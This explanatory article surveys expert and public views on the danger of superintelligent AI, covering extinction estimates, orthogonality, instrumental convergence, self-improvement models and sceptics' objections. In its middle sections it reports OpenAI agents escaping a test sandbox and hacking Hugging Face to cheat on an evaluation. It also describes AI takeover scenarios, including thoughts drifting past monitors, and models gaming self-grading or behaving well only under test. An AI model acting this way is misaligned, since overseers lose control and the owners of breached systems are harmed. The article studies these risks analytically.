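# Is it dangerous to build AI far smarter than humans? What experts and the public believe, and how their views have changed

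## What does it mean to call smarter-than-human AI dangerous?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Some AI researchers, including some at those companies, believe that building it would amount to creating a new species more powerful than humans, which could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Other researchers think this is unlikely, or too speculative to guide decisions.

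To call such AI dangerous is to take a position on at least four questions:

1. Can anyone build AI far more capable than people?
2. When will that happen?
3. Would it cause a catastrophe?
4. Is it therefore unacceptable to build it?

People often confuse the questions of when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will be dangerous, and whether to build it. Showing that it is fifty years away doesn't show whether it will be safe then, and someone can expect it by 2030 without thinking it will kill anybody. A person can also think a catastrophe quite possible and still want to go ahead, because the benefits look large enough or because somebody worse would otherwise get there first. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers several of these questions separately in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Slightly more of them wanted faster progress than slower, even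 though over a third gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The other questions have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet, but whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain from it and on who gets to decide.

### How smart is smarter than human?

Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People disagree a lot about what counts as "roughly", and forecasts that use different definitions are about different events.

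The research group AI Impacts, which ran the survey by Grace and colleagues, asks instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, even if nobody has adopted it. This is a demanding standard if read literally, since an AI that outdid every living mathematician but could not wire a new house would fail it.

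AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts in the 2023 survey put the two milestones about seventy years apart. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it.

Superintelligence is a further step again, because a machine could beat ordinary workers at their jobs without leaving the best humans far behind.

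None of this would be especially alarming if very capable machines reliably did what people wanted. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. The survey included a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view of the problem, which is that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse. A misaligned system does harm its makers never intended, whereas a system that helps a terrorist with a biological weapon may be working exactly as designed. Either could be catastrophic, but the comparison with a rival species is mainly about misalignment.

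### From Turing to the Senate

The worry is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that machines would come to dominate the Earth and recommended destroying all of them, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) sounded calmer in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machine thinking had started it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

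I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism for the idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement.

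Good's most famous sentence describes the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often stop there, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The original adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept this condition when he quoted the sentence in a passage available on Bookmate.

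Good had written in 1959 that the explosion could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". In 1970 he explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose people with little reason to fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Yet his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended.

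Good's answers to the four questions were roughly: yes, by 2000, possibly, and build it anyway. He was wrong about the date, which is a reason to be wary of confident timelines but doesn't show whether he was wrong about the rest.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. The book did much to make the subject respectable, but for another decade the discussion remained largely among specialists.

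That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). By then, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was gathering colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers. That week, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely exchange estimates of the chance of human extinction.

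### What counts as doom?

Researchers' slang for such an estimate is p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The article adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three endpoints. Extinction means that no living human remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment could leave everyone alive and even prosperous, but with no meaningful influence over civilisation's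 direction and no realistic way to regain it. How bad disempowerment would be depends partly on one's values. Some people who work on these risks would not consider it a disaster if the AI systems in charge carried on human values.

Forecasters often ask about a different outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a mid-2026 survey, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

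Humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone being killed, so the probability of existential catastrophe can be higher than the probability that 10% of people die. A forecaster could consistently give a 5% chance to mass death and a 30% chance to existential catastrophe.

Nearly all cases of extinction would also count as catastrophes, but estimates of the two risks can be far apart. In a 2022 tournament on risks from all causes, the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting contests) gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

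Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, has given separate figures for several outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists them together:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over at some point | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
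| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The first two figures are close but describe different events. Only 11 points of the 20% come from an AI takeover, and the other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars in a period of very rapid change. Christiano then adds 15 points for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia, which brings the total to 46% (22 + 9 + 15). A journalist could accurately report his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%.

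Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would probably kill a large fraction of humanity but seems unlikely to kill everyone.

Estimates of danger depend on the conditions they assume as well as the outcome they describe. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a median 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that differ in their endpoint, time horizon or starting assumptions.

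Sources also use the word "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute classes damage on that scale as a "major harm event" and sets its threshold for catastrophe far higher.

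### Why a small probability can be enough

About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million, even without counting the people who would have been born later. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, but Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from a mistake that humanity does not recover from.

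In a comparison from Axios, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not yet know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would tolerate that risk, or even a one-in-a-hundred risk, from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. So a sceptic who shows that superintelligence carries a 1% risk of catastrophe rather than 10% has made real progress, but has not yet shown that the risk is acceptable.

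The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, and its flaws partly strengthen and partly weaken the case against building superintelligence. Passengers can refuse to board, whereas people who never agreed to the building of superintelligence would bear the risk anyway. Aircraft engineers can base their estimates on tests and crash records, but Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who has put the danger at 10% to 20%, says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Grounding a bad aircraft also does fairly little harm, while refusing to build superintelligence could be the more dangerous choice if Good was right that humanity's survival depends on it.

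If the probability of human extinction were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be eight. So the fact that nobody can rule out extinction is a poor argument for treating superintelligence as an emergency. To justify alarm, there must be some reason to believe the probability is more than negligible.

### The median and the mean

Surveys usually summarize many people's probabilities with a single figure, and the choice of figure can change how high the risk appears. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 22% and 70%.

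The median is the middle answer when all of them are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, here 100% divided by five, or 20%. That is four times the median, and none of the five researchers gave that answer. If the most worried researcher moved from 70% to 95%, the mean would rise to 25% and the median would stay at 5%.

When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher probabilities. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't reflect how high that minority's estimates are. The mean does, which matters if the minority has noticed something that the others have missed.

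## Why might AI far smarter than humans be a threat?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people decide to do about forests, hunting and national parks. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Campanella (2024) recounts in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line by chance around ten million years ago, and that the two species still share almost 98% of their genes. Gorillas came to depend on human decisions without their ancestors losing a war.

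The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this worry the "second species" argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Shorter version of report on existential risk* that at least part of humanity is learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species", perhaps a much more powerful one, before anybody understands it or knows how to control it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, for example, but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power depends heavily on culture, technology and large groups. But AI systems could also form groups and use technology, and they are far easier to copy than people.

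The biggest weakness of this comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train an AI system, what to connect it to and whether to switch it on. The gorilla problem is a reason to think that a large gap in ability can decide who is in charge. It doesn't show that people would fail to control something they had built. Showing that takes a separate argument about how developers make these systems.

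AI does seem to have room to become far more capable than humans. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip can run through about two billion cycles in that time. Carlsmith also notes that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Faster parts make it unlikely that human ability is the limit, though they don't guarantee better thinking. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional in a match to never losing one to the best. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it's a weaker guide to how AI would do in science or politics.

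### Intelligent enough to know better

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at predicting what will happen and finding actions that bring about a given result. A chemist can know everything about a poison's effects, for example, and that knowledge doesn't determine whether the chemist wants to use it. Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out that killing everyone is wrong, but on this view, working that out would not by itself protect anyone.

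The thesis is only that a brilliant machine with terrible aims is possible. To judge how likely a real laboratory is to produce one, we have to look at how AI systems get their aims.

Developers do not write an AI's aims line by line. They adjust billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs score well, which is why an interview with Nate Soares, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". Different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose developers reward an assistant whenever users rate its answers highly. It might come to aim at helping people, flattering them, or getting high ratings by any available means. Nobody could tell which aim it had until it found a way to edit the ratings.

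Evolution is a loose precedent for AI pursuing goals other than the ones it was trained for. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. Carlsmith finds comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering".

It is also hard to check an AI's aims, because testers mostly see its behaviour. A system with the wrong aims that recognised a test would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. Developers could therefore find it much easier to build a system that looks safe than one that is safe. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and doubts that anyone clearly anticipated all of them.

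### Why would it seek power?

A machine with odd aims might still be harmless. For example, it isn't obvious why a superintelligence whose only goal was to catalogue beetles would endanger people.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. An AI built to catalogue beetles would get further with more money, computers and robots to search the rainforest, and it would catalogue fewer beetles if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal. The same reasoning applies to an AI trying to cure cancer or maximise a bank's profits, and none of these AIs needs to value power for its own sake.

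If this is right, losing control of such a system would be unlike other industrial accidents. Carlsmith compares it with a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to contain it, and could outthink them.

People usually answer the objection that machines don't want anything by saying that the danger depends on what a system does, not on whether it feels desire. A satnav doesn't want to reach Leeds, for example, but it will still find a way around a closed road. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised roughly this objection in a January 2025 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) places his arguments from that period in the first "layer" of the debate, meaning the ones that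 come to mind immediately and already have well-known rejoinders.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that the argument is conditional. Resources and continued operation may help a system achieve its objective, but whether it pursues them depends on how it works and what constrains it. A program that answers one question and stops has little use for a data centre. Even a system with long-term plans might find it easier to cooperate with people than to fight them.

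### The agents that cheated on a test

A real, small-scale example of this argument emerged in July 2026. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills.

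OpenAI published a longer account in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One monitoring tool sent the company an alert on 27 June.

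Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagreed with headlines that described the agents as having gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that the agent had basically cheated.

Woodward is probably right, but this is less reassuring than it may seem. The argument that AI is dangerous depends on a system pursuing an objective by means its makers did not intend and would have forbidden, which can happen without a rebellion. The agents did this when they gained access to other people's computers because it helped them get a high score. The missed warnings are also evidence against the idea that developers will reliably notice when something is going wrong.

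The incident is much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument. OpenAI was testing these models on hacking, so their hacking is not very surprising. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power or prevent their own shutdown. People also found out and responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted in September, and models hacking to get a test score does not overturn that judgement.

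### How fast could AI improve itself?

People can learn from incidents like this if they have time before the next one. With recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion", they might not have that time.

A simple growth model shows what this depends on. Call the capability of AI *A*, and suppose that it grows at a rate proportional to *A* to the power *r*:

dA/dt = c·Aʳ

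The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* describes how strongly today's capability speeds up further progress. It is higher if more capable AI is much better at doing research, and lower if the remaining discoveries quickly get harder to find.

In this model each doubling of capability takes 2 to the power (1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

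| Value of r | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 2 years |

When *r* is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is two years in the bottom row. That is physically impossible, so the model must fail at some point as developers run short of chips, electricity or good ideas. AI could still become far more capable before then.

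In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) develops a more realistic model with a similar threshold. He divides the boost that a small improvement in AI gives to later research by the rate at which further research gets harder. The result works rather like the reproduction number of a disease, in that improvements lead to larger improvements if it is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

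AI can therefore improve quickly without its progress being self-amplifying. Spending more on chips, for example, can speed up progress without pushing the reproduction number above 1. An industry could also cross that threshold without anyone noticing at first, because the initial acceleration would be slight. Even after that, in Burtsev's model, an improvement can multiply by no more than the reproduction number in each development cycle, so the months it takes to train and test a successor limit the speed. The process can also come to an end, since each line of research gets harder as it nears its limits.

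AI companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own research and gain another 0.6 from the other's. Neither is self-amplifying alone, but together they reach 1.2. A company could then truthfully report that its own AI was not in runaway self-improvement, even though the industry as a whole was.

Nobody knows what the end of such a process would look like. In October 2026, Conitzer attended a meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start one. Its members' suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer suspects that they were imagining different futures, with some picturing a much stronger version of today's AI and others a system that runs its own factories. A third possibility is AI that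 understands the world in ways people cannot follow, so that they could not give it useful feedback.

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an explosion of this kind. Slower progress could lead to the same outcome, but it would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

### Candles in a wooden house

Competition may keep companies building superintelligence even if it is dangerous. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development. According to Axios, they say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

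Conitzer uses a two-player game to check whether the label fits. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes some expected damage to both.

Suppose first that two launches do twice as much damage as one, and that each launch gains the launcher 1 but does 3/4 damage to both players. If neither launches, both get 0. A player who launches alone gets 1/4 and leaves the other with −3/4. If both launch, each ends up with −1/2. Launching always improves a player's own result by 1/4, so both launch and both lose. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only when the damage per launch is between 1/2 and 1. If the damage is lower, both players gain when both launch. If it's higher, even a completely selfish player does better by not launching.

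The game changes if a second launch adds no further damage, perhaps because self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does. Conitzer's formulas then give these results:

| Damage from a launch | If damage adds up | If a second launch adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both launch and gain | Both launch and gain |
| 3/4 | Both launch and lose | Both launch and gain slightly |
| 3/2 | Neither launches | Either both launch or neither does |

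Conitzer explains the bottom right-hand case with a story about two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one neighbour's candles are enough to burn it down, so once one is lighting them, the other may as well enjoy some too. Yet both would rather nobody lit any, and neither would light them if the other didn't. Conitzer suggests they could have got into the habit when only tiny candles were on sale.

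People who fear extinction are mostly describing the flammable house, since humanity can die out only once. In that situation, each side wants to keep an agreement as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable ways of checking compliance might be enough. A prisoner's dilemma would be harder to resolve, because each side would gain by breaking the agreement and somebody would have to enforce it.

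The players also have to agree about the danger. A company that puts the damage below 1 will launch whatever its rival does, and its worried rival then does best by launching too, so one sufficiently optimistic company can be enough to cause a disaster.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, was among those at the meeting who rejected the prisoner's dilemma label. He told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown would be hard to arrange, but that the agreement of fewer than ten people would probably be enough.

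### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Multiplying them gives the probability that all six hold:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
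| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

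Carlsmith rounded the answer to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". The third and fifth premises, on how hard alignment is and whether the problem would grow to affect all of humanity, lower the total the most. Raising both from 40% to 80% gives about 21%, while lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%. Two people could therefore accept the whole structure of the argument and still reach estimates sixteen times apart because they disagree about two hard questions.

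Treating the first two premises as certain instead gives about 10%, and that assumption is easier to defend now than it was in 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also mislead. Someone who gave each of the six premises a 90% chance would still get only 53%, and adding more steps can make any disaster look unlikely. Soares has objected that it may be more natural to ask how many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith discusses this kind of problem in an appendix. His estimate is also narrower than most people's p(doom), because it leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those that people cause by misusing AI.

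### Why some people think it would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean it literally. They also contributed to *The Problem*, a separate introduction in which Bensinger and colleagues call human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. But they think drastic government action could prevent it.

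Yudkowsky and Soares's title assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so Carlsmith's first two premises are already granted. Giving each of the other four a 95% chance would still put the chance of disaster at only 81%. They are more confident than that because they regard disaster as the default outcome. They think that only a tiny fraction of the aims a superintelligence might have would leave room for people, that current training methods are too imprecise to give it one of those aims, and that developers would have to succeed on the first attempt. In their view, the machine would use the planet's matter and energy for something else, and people would die as a side effect, even if it hated no one.

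This is a bit like being confident that a lottery ticket will lose, which doesn't take a chain of six premises because almost all tickets lose. The analogy is imperfect because lottery numbers are drawn at random, while developers are at least trying to choose their systems' aims. The disagreement is largely about how much that effort achieves, and whether the results would survive a great increase in intelligence.

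In the book's takeover story, as Conitzer describes it, the AI's thoughts gradually drift into something like a different language, with different concepts as well as different words. Safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts then stop recognising them. A system that passed every check when its developers installed the safeguards could later have dangerous thoughts that the same checks miss, even if it never tried to deceive anyone.

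Gowers thought the book was better than its reviews had suggested, but he was still far too uncertain to urge any particular view on others. Ryan Greenblatt accepts most of the argument but rejects the word "everyone".

Irving is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. In an October essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He thinks an AI system could kill everyone with just four kinds of skill, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He considers these skills very close to what AI companies already train their systems to do.

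Irving's 50% reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. He does not claim the figure is precise. That basis makes it a different sort of number from Carlsmith's, and in one way weaker, since someone else could look at the same disputes and settle on 10%. Irving wants a pause in AI development now, and 10% would hardly weaken his case.

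## What are the strongest reasons to doubt the danger?

Most sceptics reject a particular step in the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, such as the idea that a more capable AI would gain power, that it could keep improving itself, or that people would fail to correct it in time. Others accept that there may be some danger but think that talking about extinction does harm, or that refusing to build superintelligence would lead to more deaths than building it. Few sceptics claim to have proved that superintelligence would be safe.

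### Capability is not power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known alternative to the "second species" picture. They expect AI to transform society roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control. In their view, people who fear superintelligence confuse capability with power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

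Chess counts against this view, because a human helped by a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move the program suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think few real tasks are like chess. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so it would be odd if they were already close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained teams with good tools, and that much of the remaining error is due to chance. Who is right about persuasion matters because it is one of the four skills that Irving thinks an AI would need to kill everyone.

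They also argue that powerful technologies spread slowly. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing, whereas AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Slow adoption would give people many chances to decide what AI may do. A hospital could let it read scans, for example, but not change prescriptions.

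Alexander's full reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The events of 2026 support part of this reply. Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI in places like hospitals, but it doesn't protect a company from being hacked by an AI system it never adopted. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

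Narayanan and Kapoor have partly changed their minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they called control an unsolved problem, although they thought known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They also admitted paying too little attention to dangers during development and testing, being too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimating how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

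Their claim about the wider economy has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. But the original essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Somebody could accept that median outcome and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%.

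The theory is also conditional. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it as correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement makes AI depart from the pattern of past technologies. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

### Do good ideas run out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is improbable. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but by the end a given amount of research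 effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as in 1971.

Bottlenecks could slow progress further. If AI made nine-tenths of the work of improving AI instantaneous but could not speed up the other tenth, the whole process would go only ten times faster. The slow tenth might include building chip factories and power stations, or waiting for experiments to finish.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue indefinitely. A well-known 1960 model of population growth implied that the number of people on Earth would become infinite by 2026, but it has reached only about eight billion.

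These are good reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating for long, but they don't rule out a dangerous amount of it. In the growth model from the previous section, they don't necessarily push the exponent *r* below 1, because better AI might increase research effort faster than the problems get harder. Chip research also had diminishing returns, but companies kept spending more on it, so the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. A company with an AI researcher could increase its research effort by running more copies of it, but it would need more chips to run them.

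One of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, including in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating therefore multiply a player's advantage, and such gains have taken chess programs far beyond every human player.

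*Lossy self-improvement* makes a related case for a "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, and noted that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Penicillin, the transistor and the computer all came later, so the peak is a poor guide to whether large discoveries are still to come.

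Carlsmith argues that AI could become dangerous gradually, even without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad replies that the claim of a slower danger needs a different and more detailed defence. If progress takes decades, rival AI projects and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how a single system would end up in charge. The system would also have to be capable of destroying humanity or permanently disempowering it. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

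He adds that if the danger is distant, people might do better to leave it to a richer, better-informed generation. This point has become much weaker since 2024, because AI companies are already using AI to build AI. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude was reportedly writing over 80% of the code the company added to its software.

### When nobody can mark the homework

That figure for Claude appears in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers that identifies another limit on self-improvement. An AI system can train on its own work only if there is a way to tell good work from bad. Computer code can be tested and mathematical proofs can be confirmed by a proof checker, so AI has taught itself a great deal in both fields. Where no reliable check exists, it tends to get stuck or learn the wrong thing. For example, systems that grade their own answers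 can learn to produce answers that get high grades without being good.

One experiment in the survey asked nine language models to revise their own translations of literary texts. The revisions mostly improved style and fluency and did much less for faithfulness to the original, so a model can make a mistranslated sentence read better without correcting it.

Many judgements in AI research are hard to check, especially about which problems are worth working on. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against a runaway process in mid-2026, though newer models may do better.

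The limit is not very reassuring, however, because some dangerous abilities are easy to check. A hacker knows whether the password worked, and a company can measure whether a new training method raises its models' scores. Checking whether a model has acquired the right aims is much harder, for the reasons in the previous section. If AI improves fastest where success is easy to measure, its ability to do damage could improve faster than anyone's ability to align it.

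The survey could also miss the most advanced attempts at self-improvement, as its authors acknowledge. Those attempts probably happen inside AI companies, and outsiders can see only what the companies choose to publish.

### Could people simply give it safe goals?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, has long dismissed the fear of an AI takeover. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines, which did not evolve in competition with one another, would have them only if somebody built them in. Many brilliant scientists have no interest in running a country, which suggests that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire for power.

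LeCun has also proposed a way to build safer machines. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the ones that best satisfy its objectives. Engineers would permanently fix some of these objectives, including limits on what the system may do. The system would follow those limits because it would choose all its actions by these objectives.

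This is a serious answer to the claim that nobody can ever know an AI's goals, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from instrumental convergence. Even without a survival instinct, the beetle-cataloguing AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

A fixed rule against harming people would help only if the machine could recognise harm. Suppose its harm detector wrongly approves just one bad plan in a million. A planner that considers a billion bad plans will find about a thousand that get through, and some of them may look like excellent ways to achieve the objective. The detector therefore has to be more accurate when the planner is better at searching.

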